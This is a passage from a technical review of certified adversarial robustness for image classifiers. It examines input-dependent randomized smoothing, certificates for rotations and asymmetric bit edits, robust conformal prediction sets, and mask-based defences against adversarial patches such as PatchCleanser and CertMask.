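Hong and colleagues present their theorem as the answer to the problem of changing noise. They write that in earlier methods the noise at x + δ may follow a different distribution from the noise at x, which threatens soundness, and that the memory used to fix this reduces performance. Their noise depends only on x and stays the same for every perturbed version, so the theorem compares x and x + δ under the same noise distribution. They describe the certificate as a region that conceptually ensures robustness around x, "rather than actually injecting noise into the perturbed inputs". They argue that smoothing depends on the clean input anyway, because every certified radius comes from class probabilities measured at x.

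The theorem is true, and it follows from the constant-noise version once σ(x) and μ(x) are treated as constants. But certification-wise noise makes the classifier itself depend on the clean input x, whereas in ordinary smoothing only the evaluator's calculation depends on it.

### The frozen classifier and the one a defender can run

In the proof of Theorem 7, the classifier at x + δ uses the levels and offsets computed from x. Each clean input x therefore defines its own classifier, g_x. The theorem establishes that g_x(x') = g_x(x) for every x' in the region. A defender who has only x' can compute g_x'(x'), but the theorem does not relate that value to g_x(x').

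The one-dimensional example satisfies Theorem 7 with the offset set to zero. At 1, g_0 returns A with 96% of the votes, while the rule the defender can run returns B with 99%. UCAN's prediction algorithm generates the noise for the input it receives and counts the votes, so on a perturbed input x' it also returns g_x'(x').

To run g_x, a defender would need σ(x) and μ(x), which depend on the clean input x and are unknown to the defender under the usual threat model. A trusted device could in principle compute them before the adversary perturbs x and deliver them unaltered along with x', but it could just as easily classify x and deliver the label.

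The offsets deserve more attention than the noise levels, because they can carry a copy of the image. Suppose μ(x) = x, which the cap on UCAN's offsets would permit for pixel values between 0 and 1. At a perturbed input, the frozen classifier gives f the input

x + δ + x + noise = 2x + δ + noise.

The picture has doubled in strength, but the perturbation has not. The deployed rule would compute the offset from x' and give f the input 2x + 2δ + noise, so the perturbation would double as well. If σ = 1 and p_A = 0.95 in the two-class case, the certified radius is 1.64 for g_x but only half that, 0.82, for the deployed rule. This illustration is a reconstruction, and UCAN's trained offsets are more complicated. Hong and colleagues observe that their generator produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise, and that objects remain recognisable even at noise levels near 1. The example suggests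 one way that could happen.

### Which of UCAN's gains a defender keeps

The pattern-wise and dataset-wise generators avoid this difficulty. They use the same noise levels and offsets for every input, so g_x and g_x' are the same classifier. A defender can run it on any input, and the certificates hold at both x and x'.

These two generators improve only a little on constant noise when measured by the ordinary certified radius. Hong and colleagues tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and describe the improvement from dataset-wise noise as modest. Pattern-wise noise helps only slightly and lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both do much better on a second measure, which reflects the volume of the certified region by replacing the smallest noise level with the geometric mean of all the levels. This measure doesn't bound what an adversary can do. For two pixels with noise levels of 0.5 and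 2 and an ordinary radius of 1, the measure equals 1, but a change of 0.6 in the first pixel already leaves the certified region.

The large gains all come from certification-wise noise, which is used in every comparison with other published methods. On CIFAR-10, it gives a certified accuracy of 65% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in the comparison. This is the paper's headline relative improvement of 182.6%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 3.5 rises from 19% to 38%. These figures are all for the frozen classifiers, and Theorem 7 does not imply that they are lower bounds on the deployed rule's accuracy under attack.

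A plausibility check of the kind Tramèr applied to detectors supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, UCAN's certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 70%, compared with 25% and 32% for the two earlier smoothing methods in the table. A deployable classifier's certified accuracy can never exceed its accuracy under attack, and in 2023 Palumbo and colleagues gave 66.6% as the best known accuracy under attack. Later networks may have exceeded that figure. Even so, certifying a higher accuracy with an ordinary ResNet-110 would have been a startling advance, and the frozen noise is a simpler explanation.

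Another weakness is that the ImageNet comparison lists a certified accuracy of 41% at a radius of 0.5 for the diffusion denoiser of Carlini and colleagues. They reported 71.1%, which is higher than UCAN's 62%.

### Choosing the noise from the received input

Two recent methods adapt to x' and still provide a guarantee for the classifier that is actually used. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) lets the defender look at the input several times, each time through fresh noise, and decide after each look what to examine next. For example, the first look might locate the object in a photograph so that the second can focus on it. A final classifier then assigns a label based on all the noisy results.

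The proof uses differential privacy, as the adaptive denoiser of Shpilevskiy and colleagues does. If the adversary moves the input by a distance r, a look with noise level σ_i shifts by at most r/σ_i standard deviations. The composition rule of differential privacy bounds the total effect of k looks by a shift of

r · √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_k²).

Several noisy looks at an input, with noise levels σ_i, have the same combined effect as a single look at a level σ for which 1/σ² equals the sum of the terms 1/σ_i². Two looks at a level of 0.71 therefore give the same certified radius as ordinary smoothing at 0.5, even if the second look depends on the result of the first.

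The adaptation is safe because each decision depends on the input only through earlier noisy results, and the sum already includes how sensitive those results are to the adversary. The bound therefore holds even though the defender may focus on one part of x' when it might have focused on a different part of x. In the one-dimensional example, by contrast, the rule sets σ from the exact input, and the certificate does not account for how much that choice reveals. Sun and colleagues object that the method only divides up a fixed amount of noise, so it does not really choose a level for each input.

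Sun and colleagues' own method does choose σ for each input. It relies on the fact that σ can vary across the input space as long as it is constant on the ball being certified. If σ(z) = σ(x') for every z within a distance R_σ of x', and the ordinary certificate at x' has radius R_c, then the deployed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within min(R_σ, R_c) of x'. Sun and colleagues prove this with a Lipschitz argument, but it also follows directly from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, because the deployed classifier is identical to g_x' within R_σ of x'.

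The remaining problem is to prove that σ is constant near x'. Sun and colleagues treat the choice of σ as a classification task, with a short list of permitted noise levels as the classes, and smooth that classifier too. For each received input, the defender proceeds as follows.

1. An estimator network votes on noisy copies of x', made with a fixed level at least as large as any on the list. The winning class is the level σ for this input, and the smoothing theorem gives R_σ.
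2. The main classifier votes on new noisy copies of x' made with that σ, and the theorem gives R_c.
3. The defender returns the class from the second vote with the smaller of R_σ and R_c as its radius.

Each of the two votes has a small chance of producing a false bound, so the defender gives each one half of the permitted failure probability, which barely changes the certified radius.

If the final radius is at least ε, the clean input x lies inside the ball. The defender then knows which noise level and class x would have received, without knowing x. In the one-dimensional example, the estimator would have to switch levels somewhere between 0 and 1, so R_σ at 0 would be less than 1 and the false claim about the input 1 could not arise. The limits found by Súkeník and colleagues don't apply here, because they require σ to differ between two points of the same certified ball.

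To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues label each training image with the noise level that gives it the largest certified radius. They estimate the radius from only 100 noisy copies of the image. If the estimator chooses the wrong level, the certified radius is smaller than it could have been, but the certificate still holds.

On CIFAR-10, they report relative improvements over earlier input-dependent methods of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, they report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The second vote adds about 60% to the running time. The method is weakest when two noise levels suit an input about equally well. The estimator's vote is then likely to be close and R_σ is likely to be small, even though the main classifier might have given a large radius with either level.

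## Rotated images and unequal edits: computing the possible originals

A certificate around the received input x' is guaranteed to cover the clean input x only if the adversary would also be allowed to make the reverse change, from x' back to x. Additive perturbations meet this condition. Rotations with interpolation do not, nor do edits that can switch bits on but not off. In those two cases, the defender has to work out which clean inputs could have led to x', and the certificate has to cover all of them.

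### Why rotating back does not restore the image

A digital image has values only at fixed grid points. After a rotation, the new grid points fall between the old ones, so the software has to interpolate. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the four old pixels around the spot it came from.

Averaging loses detail. For example, if the row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 moves half a pixel to the right, each new pixel is the mean of two neighbours, so the bright pixel becomes two pixels of 0.5. Moving the row half a pixel back doesn't restore the original, because it spreads the brightness over three pixels with values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The result is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.61 from the original.

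A long row of alternating 0s and 1s fares worse. A shift of half a pixel turns every pixel except those at the ends into 0.5, and any further shift leaves the row grey. Every classifier therefore gives the same answer on all shifted versions of this x', yet a classifier may well label the grey row and the striped row differently. The grey row also has possible originals that are far apart. It could have come from 0, 1, 0, 1 or from 1, 0, 1, 0, which differ by the maximum amount in every pixel. (This example is a reconstruction.)

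Fischer and colleagues call a family of transformations composable if applying one with parameter γ and then one with parameter β is the same as applying a single one with parameter β + γ. Additive noise is composable, and so is a change in a recording's volume, measured in decibels. With a composable family, the transformation with parameter −γ undoes the one with parameter γ, and randomized smoothing works almost unchanged. The defender applies the transformation with many random parameters instead of adding noise to the pixels, then takes a vote. The formula of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gives the certified radius in decibels or degrees.

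Even volume changes compose only as long as the recording format can store the result. In a test on 100 recordings with altered volume, the rounding error was at most 0.0055 for 92. The error was far larger for the other eight because amplification had pushed parts of the signal past the largest value that the 16-bit format can store. Clipping removes everything above that value, and turning the volume down again does not restore it.

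### Smoothing over angles and over pixels

Rotation with interpolation is not composable, but it comes close, and Fischer and colleagues make up the difference with a second layer of smoothing. Let T_γ(x) be the image x rotated by an angle γ and interpolated. The adversary sends x' = T_γ(x), and the defender rotates x' by a random angle β. If rotations composed, the result would be T_{β+γ}(x), a single rotation of the clean image. The gap between the two is the interpolation error:

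e(β, γ, x) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x).

Suppose the ℓ2 length of this error is at most E. The defender classifies each rotated copy of x' with an ordinary smoothed classifier. If the certified radius of this inner classifier is at least E, it gives the same answer on T_{β+γ}(x), an image that the defender never sees.

The outer vote counts the inner answers over many random angles. Because of the inner certificates, a vote over rotations of x' is equivalent to a vote over rotations of x with the angles centred on γ instead of zero. The formula then gives a certified angle, which is how far the centre can move before the winner might change. If the certified angle is at least as large as any rotation the adversary may use, moving the centre from γ to zero cannot change the winner, so x and x' get the same class.

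The bound E need not hold for every random angle β. If it fails with probability at most ρ, the defender subtracts ρ from the winning vote share and adds it to the runner-up's. On MNIST, Fischer and colleagues use 200 random angles with a standard deviation of 30°, and ρ = 0.001. If all 200 copies get the same label, the certified angle is about 57°, which is also the median they report. Each rotated copy needs 10,000 noisy copies, so one certificate takes at least two million runs of the network.

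A large E requires strong noise in the inner vote, which lowers accuracy, so the method depends on keeping the error small. Most of the reduction in error comes from two preprocessing steps. A circular vignette blacks out the corners, where rotation brings in pixels from outside the frame, and a Gaussian blur removes the fine detail where most of the interpolation error lies. On CIFAR-10, the largest error observed was 0.51 with both steps and 18.17 with neither. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 0.91 and 75.69.

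### Bounding the error without the clean image

The interpolation error depends on x, which the defender does not have. The individual method of Fischer and colleagues replaces x with every image that could have produced x' at some allowed angle. For each pixel of the original, it computes an interval that must contain the true value:

1. For each pixel of x', find the region of the original image that it could have come from, over all allowed angles.
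2. Use the received pixel's value and the interpolation formula to bound each original pixel that may have contributed to it, letting the other contributors take any value from 0 to 1.
3. Intersect the bounds that different received pixels give for the same original pixel.

The worked example bounds the original pixel at (3, 3) when the rotation angle is between 23° and 26°. Pixels lie at odd coordinates, so neighbours are two units apart. The received pixel at (5, 1) has a value of about 0.90, inferred from the published bounds. Rotating its position back gives a point between 4.06 and 4.21 on the first axis and between 2.85 and 3.11 on the second.

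Suppose the second coordinate was 3 or more. The received value is then an average of the original pixels at (3, 3), (5, 3), (3, 5) and (5, 5). The pixel at (3, 3) counts least if the true position was the far corner of the region, (4.21, 3.11). Its weight there is

(5 − 4.21)/2 × (5 − 3.11)/2 ≈ 0.37,

and the other three pixels share the remaining 0.63. Even if all three were fully white, they would contribute only 0.63 of the received 0.90. The pixel at (3, 3) must supply the other 0.27, so its value is at least 0.27/0.37, or about 0.73. The same formula gives an upper bound above 2, which is no help, since no pixel exceeds 1.

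If the second coordinate was below 3, a different set of neighbours contributes and the lower bound is 0.72. The defender does not know which case applies, so they have to keep the weaker bound. Other received pixels then tighten it slightly, which narrows the defender's initial interval of [0, 1] to [0.73, 1].

The first pass assumes only that neighbouring pixels lie in [0, 1]. Once every pixel has an interval, the defender can repeat the calculation using those intervals instead. Fischer and colleagues do this ten times. They also split the range of angles into smaller pieces. For some pieces, the bounds on a pixel contradict each other, which proves that no rotation by an angle in that piece could have produced x'. The defender can discard those angles, and so learns something about the rotation as well as the original.

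The finished intervals describe a box of images that contains x. The defender computes the largest interpolation error that any image in this box could have. The resulting E is never too small, but it may be larger than necessary because the box also contains many images that could not have produced x'.

On large photographs, E is much too large. For ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues obtain values of around 40, but the inner vote can handle at most about 2. Small uncertainties add up over many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an error of 0.1 in each gives an ℓ2 distance of about 39. The computed intervals still make a recognisable picture, which Fischer and colleagues take as a sign that the approach has promise.

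The intervals also depend on the adversary's interpolation method. The published calculation covers bilinear interpolation, and another method would need its own calculation. The threat model therefore has to include the interpolation method as well as the range of angles.

### What the three defences guarantee

Fischer and colleagues present the individual method (IndivSPT), a heuristic method (BaseSPT) and two versions of a distributional method (DistSPT). The figures below are from the corrected version of their paper because, according to a footnote, an implementation bug affected the certified results published at NeurIPS in 2020.

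| Defence on MNIST | How it obtains E | Certificate for a new received image | Result | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | ignores the error | none | 99% correct under attack, up to 30° | 1 s |
| Distributional, one E for all images | from training images | yes, if E holds for the unknown original | 85% certified and correct at 30° | 22 s |
| Distributional, one E per test image | from the clean test image | none | 90% certified and correct at 30° | 74 s |
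| Individual | from the received image | yes | 81% certified at 10° | 25 s |

Fischer and colleagues tested the heuristic defence against an attack that picks the worst of 100 random angles. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy under this attack from 26% to 85% for rotations of up to 30°. But its computed radius is not a certificate. When they sampled rotations within that radius, the answer changed for 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 images, or 10 of 30 with a vignette. They then assumed knowledge of the adversary's angle and replaced each double rotation with a single rotation of the clean image. All the changes disappeared, so interpolation error had caused them.

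The distributional defence with a single E can issue certificates at run time. Fischer and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST images that they had adversarially rotated by up to 30°. For 91 of them, the defence gave the correct class and certified that the original would have received the same class.

Such a certificate depends on the chosen E being large enough for the original, as it is for at least 99% of clean MNIST images. A defender who sees only x' can't tell whether its original is one of the exceptions. An adversary who can choose which images to attack might look for exceptions, such as pictures with very fine stripes (this objection is a reconstruction).

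On Restricted ImageNet, half of the test images were certified and correct at 30° with an E that covers 99% of images. A smaller E raises the certified and correct share to 61% but covers only 97% of images. On ImageNet with all its classes, the corresponding shares are 6% and 9%.

These ImageNet results have a further weakness. To choose and check E, the method requires the largest interpolation error over all angles the adversary might use. Fischer and colleagues bound this maximum rigorously on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On both versions of ImageNet, that would have taken too much computation, so they used the largest error among 10 random angles instead. They acknowledge that the certificate then formally holds only against random attacks, not against an adversary who searches for the worst angle. The 50% is therefore an estimate of what a full certificate might achieve, although they found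 that the two calculations gave similar values.

The individual method needs no assumption about how typical the original is, but Fischer and colleagues report results for it only on MNIST, and for smaller rotations. With rotations up to 10°, the classifier was correct on 82% of attacked images, and for 81% they could certify that the original had the same class. Computing E took 0.26 seconds, and the two layers of votes took 25 seconds. Without the blur, the certification rate dropped to 11%.

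For translations of up to one pixel along each axis, the classifier was correct on 75% of attacked images, and 59% had a certified radius of at least 1. The analysis took longer, about 14 seconds, because it could rule out fewer originals. Requiring a radius of 1 is slightly too weak for this adversary, because that radius covers shifts up to one pixel long, and a shift of a full pixel along both axes has length 1.41.

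### Later methods certify the clean image

Most later work on transformations starts from the clean image x, so it gives a distributional guarantee but no certificate for a new received image. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies rotations by rotating x to many closely spaced angles and certifying each copy with Gaussian smoothing. It then proves that the image at every angle in between lies within the certified radius of one of those copies. This avoids double rotations and gave a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30°.

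Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Their examples include brightness and contrast changes, Gaussian blur and translation. They count translation by whole pixels as additive if reflection fills in the edges, but this seems to fail at the borders. If the row 1, 2, 3, 4 moves one place to the right, the 4 drops off the end, and moving the row back does not recover it.

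Applying Gaussian blur by an amount α and then by β is exactly the same as blurring once by α + β, where the amount is the square of the blur's radius. But the amount is never negative, so blurring x' further never recovers x. This makes the evaluator's certificate much stronger than the defender's, as the following reconstruction shows. Suppose there are two classes and the smoothed classifier votes over copies of its input with extra blur, whose amount is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean m.

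An evaluator who has x and finds a vote share of p for the winning class can certify blurs of up to m × ln(1/(2(1 − p))), which is 3.9m at p = 0.99. A defender who has x' and finds the same share sees only copies at least as blurred as x'. These give no information about the less blurred copies of x, which make up a share 1 − e^(−α/m) of the vote at x. The winning class is therefore guaranteed only e^(−α/m) × p of the vote at x. This is more than half only if α is below m × ln(2p), which is 0.68m at p = 0.99 and reaches its maximum of 0.69m when the vote is unanimous.

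Many common corruptions have no formula that a prover could analyse. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, therefore train a neural network to imitate transformations such as zoom blur and pixelation. They add noise inside this surrogate network, certify it, and argue that the approximation error is small enough to ignore in practice. Their radius is also defined around the clean image. Working back from a pixelated image to its original would be very hard, because if each block of pixels is replaced by its average, any set of pixel values with that average is a possible original.

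Deterministic methods bound each pixel of the rotated image with linear functions of the angle and then use bound propagation. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) speeds up an earlier method of this kind by running it on graphics processors. On MNIST, the faster version certifies 98 of 100 test images for rotations of up to 30° in 0.4 seconds each, compared with 211 seconds for the earlier method. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 65 of 100 for up to 10°. On TinyImageNet, with a network not trained for rotations, it certifies 18 of 100 for up to 5°. The calculation rotates a labelled clean image x that the network already classifies correctly, so these results are all about x.

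*Certified geometric robustness* covers flat rotations and similar changes, but a moving camera also changes the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers these perspective changes. Its method is meant for networks that detect runways during landing, and the paper applies it to a network that judges whether a runway is visible. The network had no robustness training, and the method could certify only 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for camera rotations of 1°.

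### Adding and deleting bits

Undoing an edit may also be forbidden in binary data, which has no interpolation, because the adversary's budget may have different limits for switching bits on and switching them off. For example, a list of bits might record which of several thousand words occur in a document. Nearly all the bits are zero, so switching a bit on and switching one off are very different edits. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024), the adversary may change at most *a* zeros to ones and at most *d* ones to zeros.

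Getting from x' back to x means deleting every bit the adversary added and adding back every bit the adversary deleted. The possible originals of x' are therefore all the inputs that the defender can reach from x' by adding at most d bits and deleting at most a.

For example, suppose the adversary may add two bits and delete one, and the defender receives 11100. There are 21 possible originals:

| Ones deleted from 11100 | No bit added | One bit added |
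|---|---|---|
| None | 11100 | 11110, 11101 |
| One | 01100, 10100, 11000 | 01110, 01101, 10110, 10101, 11010, 11001 |
| Two | 10000, 01000, 00100 | 10010, 10001, 01010, 01001, 00110, 00101 |

A defender who forgets to swap the limits would check the inputs reachable from 11100 by adding up to two bits and deleting up to one. These 16 inputs include none of the bottom row. Suppose the classifier answers A if at least two bits are on, and B otherwise. All 16 inputs have at least two bits on, so the classifier looks robust. But the clean input may have been 10000, which the classifier labels B.

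A defender who wants to certify from x' that the clean input had the same class must make the swap, as the five-bit example shows. Zargarbashi and colleagues remark that the swap does not matter for standard certificates, because those only certify that the prediction does not change. This is right for an evaluator who starts from x.

### Prediction sets that allow for every possible original

The swap matters most for conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. The method scores how well a label fits an input, for example by using the probability that a network gives to the label. The defender scores the true labels of some clean calibration inputs and finds the threshold that 90% of these scores reach. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score reaches the threshold. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, the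 set contains the true label with at least 90% probability.

An adversary can break this guarantee by lowering the score of the true label. The robust version computes an upper bound on each label's score over every possible original of x' and includes the label if the bound reaches the threshold. Since x is one of the possible originals, the robust set for x' contains every label in the ordinary set for x. The 90% guarantee therefore still holds, and the defender doesn't need to identify x.

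For additive perturbations, randomized smoothing supplies the bound. If a label has an average score of p over noisy copies of x', its average at x is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), where r is the ℓ2 budget. With σ = 0.25, r = 0.125 and a threshold of 0.30, three made-up scores give:

| Label | Average score at x' | Highest possible score at x | In the robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 0.55 | 0.73 | yes |
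| Gibbon | 0.20 | 0.37 | yes |
| Lemur | 0.05 | 0.13 | no |

The ordinary method would have returned only "panda", but the robust one must also include "gibbon", because the adversary might have lowered the score for "gibbon" from above the threshold.

Unlike a certificate, this guarantee is about the true label. It holds only on average over many inputs, so the defender cannot conclude that this particular set has a 90% chance of containing the true label. A set with many labels may be useless even when it contains the true one, so researchers compare methods by the size of their sets.

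The first method of this kind, RSCP, used the bound above. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, showed that its guarantee is flawed in practice because it ignores the sampling error in the average score, and they repaired it. Zargarbashi and colleagues get smaller sets by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of just the average. When the sampling error is included, RSCP's sets on CIFAR-10 grow to almost all ten classes at large budgets, while theirs stay small on average.

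The defender can instead compute bounds for the calibration inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues compute the lowest score the adversary could give the true label of each calibration input, and derive a lower threshold from these worst-case scores. At run time, the defender compares the ordinary smoothed score of x' with this threshold. Because the calibration inputs are clean, the calculation uses the adversary's own limits, without the swap. It also needs only one bound per calibration input, whereas the run-time version needs one per class for every new input, or a thousand per input on ImageNet.

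*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) makes the same distinction. Its calibration-time version uses the set of inputs that the adversary can reach, and its run-time version uses the inverse set. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) tests that method and a newer one under the conditions a defender would face, where the calibration inputs are clean and the new inputs are attacked. On CIFAR-10, prediction sets computed without allowing for the attack lost their coverage, while the robust sets kept it.

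All of this assumes the calibration data is clean. If the adversary may have altered that too, the same reasoning applies to the whole dataset. Zargarbashi and colleagues consider every clean calibration set that could have led to the one they received, and use the lowest threshold that any of them would give. On CIFAR-10, an adversary who flips a single calibration label reduces the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 89.7% to 87.2%. The robust threshold raises it to 90.0%, and the average prediction set grows from 1.41 labels to 1.58.

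Altered calibration images can enlarge the robust sets much more. The sets contain 1.84 of the ten labels on average if the adversary may change three calibration images by an ℓ2 distance of 0.12 each, and 7.32 if it may change all of them by 0.25.

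## Patches and inserted text: finding a clean part of the input

Additive noise and rotation can alter every value in an input, but an adversary who puts a sticker on a road sign or adds words to a written request leaves the rest of the input unchanged. If the defender knows the maximum size of the sticker or insertion, they can make a finite set of copies of the received input x', each with a different part covered or removed, so that at least one copy contains nothing from the adversary. The defender does not know which copy that is, but some defences can still give a guarantee.

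### Covering a patch without knowing where it is

A patch adversary chooses a square of limited size anywhere in the image and replaces its pixels with any values. The defender cannot recover the clean image x, because the original pixels under the patch are gone. In a colour image, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels replaces 3,072 values. The pixels outside the patch are unchanged, so if the defender blanks out a region that contains the whole patch, the result is the same as blanking out that region in x.

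Additive noise spread over the whole image leaves no such clean copy, and no defender can reliably undo the noise. Blanking out one region leaves perturbed pixels everywhere else, and only a mask over the entire image would be certain to remove them all.

*PatchCleanser* uses a fixed set of square masks, at least one of which covers the patch wherever it is. Along one axis, masks m pixels wide that start s pixels apart cover every patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. A 32-by-32-pixel patch takes up about 2% of an ImageNet picture resized to 224 by 224 pixels. With six positions per axis, the formulas in the paper give masks 64 pixels wide that start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts at pixel 32 fits under the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 fits under the second. Combining the two axes gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture. A larger set could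 use smaller masks, but the classifier would have to run more often.

### Two rounds of masking

A majority vote over the 36 masked copies would not be safe, because the patch may be covered by only one mask, and the adversary can influence the classifier's answers on the other 35 copies. PatchCleanser therefore tests the first round's answers with a second round of masks.

1. Classify x' under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
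2. Otherwise, find the most common answer. Take each mask that gave a different answer, add every mask in the set to it in turn, and classify the results. If they all agree, return their answer.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

The table shows a made-up case with three masks. The clean image is a stop sign, and mask B covers the adversary's sticker.

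| First mask | Alone | With A added | With B added | With C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | speed limit | speed limit | stop | speed limit |
| B | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| C | speed limit | speed limit | stop | speed limit |

The most common answer in the first round is "speed limit", which is wrong. Only mask B gives a different answer, "stop", and adding a second mask never changes that answer, so the defence returns it. The defence would not compute the rows for A and C in this case, but they show that a wrong answer cannot pass the test, because adding B to any first mask removes the sticker.

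The proof follows the same steps. Suppose the classifier gives the clean image x its true label y under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. The adversary sends x', and m* is a mask that covers the patch.

- If all first-round answers agree, they must all be y, because the classifier answers y under m*.
- A mask with a wrong answer cannot pass the second round. Adding m* to it erases the patch and leaves the clean image under two masks, which the classifier labels y.
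- The defence returns the most common answer only if no mask passes. If that answer were wrong, m* would be one of the masks tested in the second round. It would pass, because every pair that includes m* shows only clean pixels.

The defence therefore returns y for every patch the adversary could use. To certify a labelled image, an evaluator runs the classifier on all pairs of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, 630 with two different masks and 36 with the same mask twice.

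The following reconstruction shows that correct answers under every single mask would not be enough. Suppose clean images a and b belong to different classes and are identical except inside two well-separated squares, each the size of a permitted patch. An adversary can start from a and copy b's pixels into the first square, or start from b and copy a's pixels into the second. The result is the same x', so no defence can label it correctly in both cases. A classifier might label a and b correctly under every single mask, since one of the squares always stays visible. But when two masks hide both squares, a and b look the same, so the pair test must fail for at least one of them. Images a and b are the counterpart of two inputs less than 2ε apart under additive noise.

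### How many images pass

*PatchCleanser* works with any image classifier. With a vision transformer, a widely used type of image network, it gave these results against one square patch at any position:

| Dataset | Share of pixels in the patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
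| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 2% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

The same network with no defence reaches 84.8% on clean ImageNet images, so the masks lower clean accuracy by about one point. The best earlier certified defence in the comparison had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0% for the 2% patch. Much of the improvement comes from being able to use a strong classifier, since the earlier methods needed networks that process only a small part of the image at a time. The masks also add computing time. With 36 masks, an image takes about 0.67 seconds on average. A faster setting with fewer, larger masks takes 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy drops to 44.3%.

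The guarantee depends on the assumed patch size. If the real patch is larger, there may be no mask that covers it, in which case the proof fails. A cautious defender can assume a larger patch, but fewer images can then be certified. Certified accuracy on ImageNet is 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, which is a quarter of the picture.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 images, it was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the pixels. It fell to 49.8% when the adversary could use any rectangle of that area, including long thin strips. It was 45.8% for two separate 1% squares, compared with 63.2% for one 2% square.

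### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent certified accuracy on ImageNet, 75.5% against a 2% patch, with a clean accuracy of 84.5%. The best earlier result it cites for a vision transformer is 64.9%, for MSGreedyCutout. CertMask uses only one round of masking, with masks placed so that exactly six of them cover any patch. If the model's answers on the masked images disagree and some class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common answer.

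The published theorems prove how many masks cover each patch, but not that this voting rule returns the right class, and the rule fails for some votes. By the paper's formula, the 2% setting needs 1,176 masks. Suppose the clean image is a panda. The six masks that cover the patch all give "panda", and the adversary can try to influence the other 1,170 answers. If one of those is also "panda", six are "gibbon" and the remaining 1,163 are "lemur", then "gibbon" is the only class with exactly six votes, and the defence returns it. (This counterexample is a reconstruction.) A real network might never produce such a vote, but a certificate has to rule it out. The 75.5% is therefore a claimed lower bound that has not been proved. The single round does not obviously save computation either, since PatchCleanser needs at most 666 masked copies in its default setting.

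Detection allows higher certified accuracy because the defender only has to notice the attack. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified detection accuracy on ImageNet of 70.1% for a vision transformer and 73.6% for a second network, both at the 2% patch size. These figures are not comparable with PatchCleanser's, because an adversary may still be able to force a warning every time and leave the system without an answer.

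Masking also works only if the visible part of the image is enough to identify the class. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. With the defence, two normally trained networks had clean accuracies of 93.8% and 96.1%, but certified accuracies of only 1.7% and 4.8%. A mask over the centre hides the digits of a speed limit, and without them the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike. With the smaller network, the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

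Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, mostly near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The defence did not change, so its proof still applies. They trained each network only once and tested on 2,000 images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but gains of more than 50 points are too large to be due to chance.

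*CertVLA* (2026) applies double masking to robots whose networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Predicted movements rarely match exactly, so the method measures how much the prediction changes when it adds a second mask, and discards the first mask if the change exceeds a threshold. As in PatchCleanser, at least one of the second masks is certain to cover the whole patch.

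### Certifying the image that arrived

All of these certified accuracies are computed offline, using true labels. The true label is unavailable at run time, and an obvious substitute is the label the classifier gives x' without masks. A run-time certificate would then require the classifier to give every two-mask copy of x' that same label.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this test cannot certify x' when the clean image passes the test but a patch changes the classifier's answer, which is when the defender most needs a certificate. Suppose the clean stop sign passes, and a sticker makes the classifier answer "speed limit" on the unmasked x'. The mask that covers the sticker restores the answer "stop", so the two answers disagree and x' gets no certificate. PatchCleanser still returns "stop", but the defender cannot prove that the clean image would have received the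 same label.

Their own method, MRCert, does certify some of these images. Patch edits are reversible, unlike rotations, so a certificate that covers every way of adding one patch to x' also covers x. But many of the images the certificate must cover differ from x in two places, because they contain both the adversary's patch and the new one.

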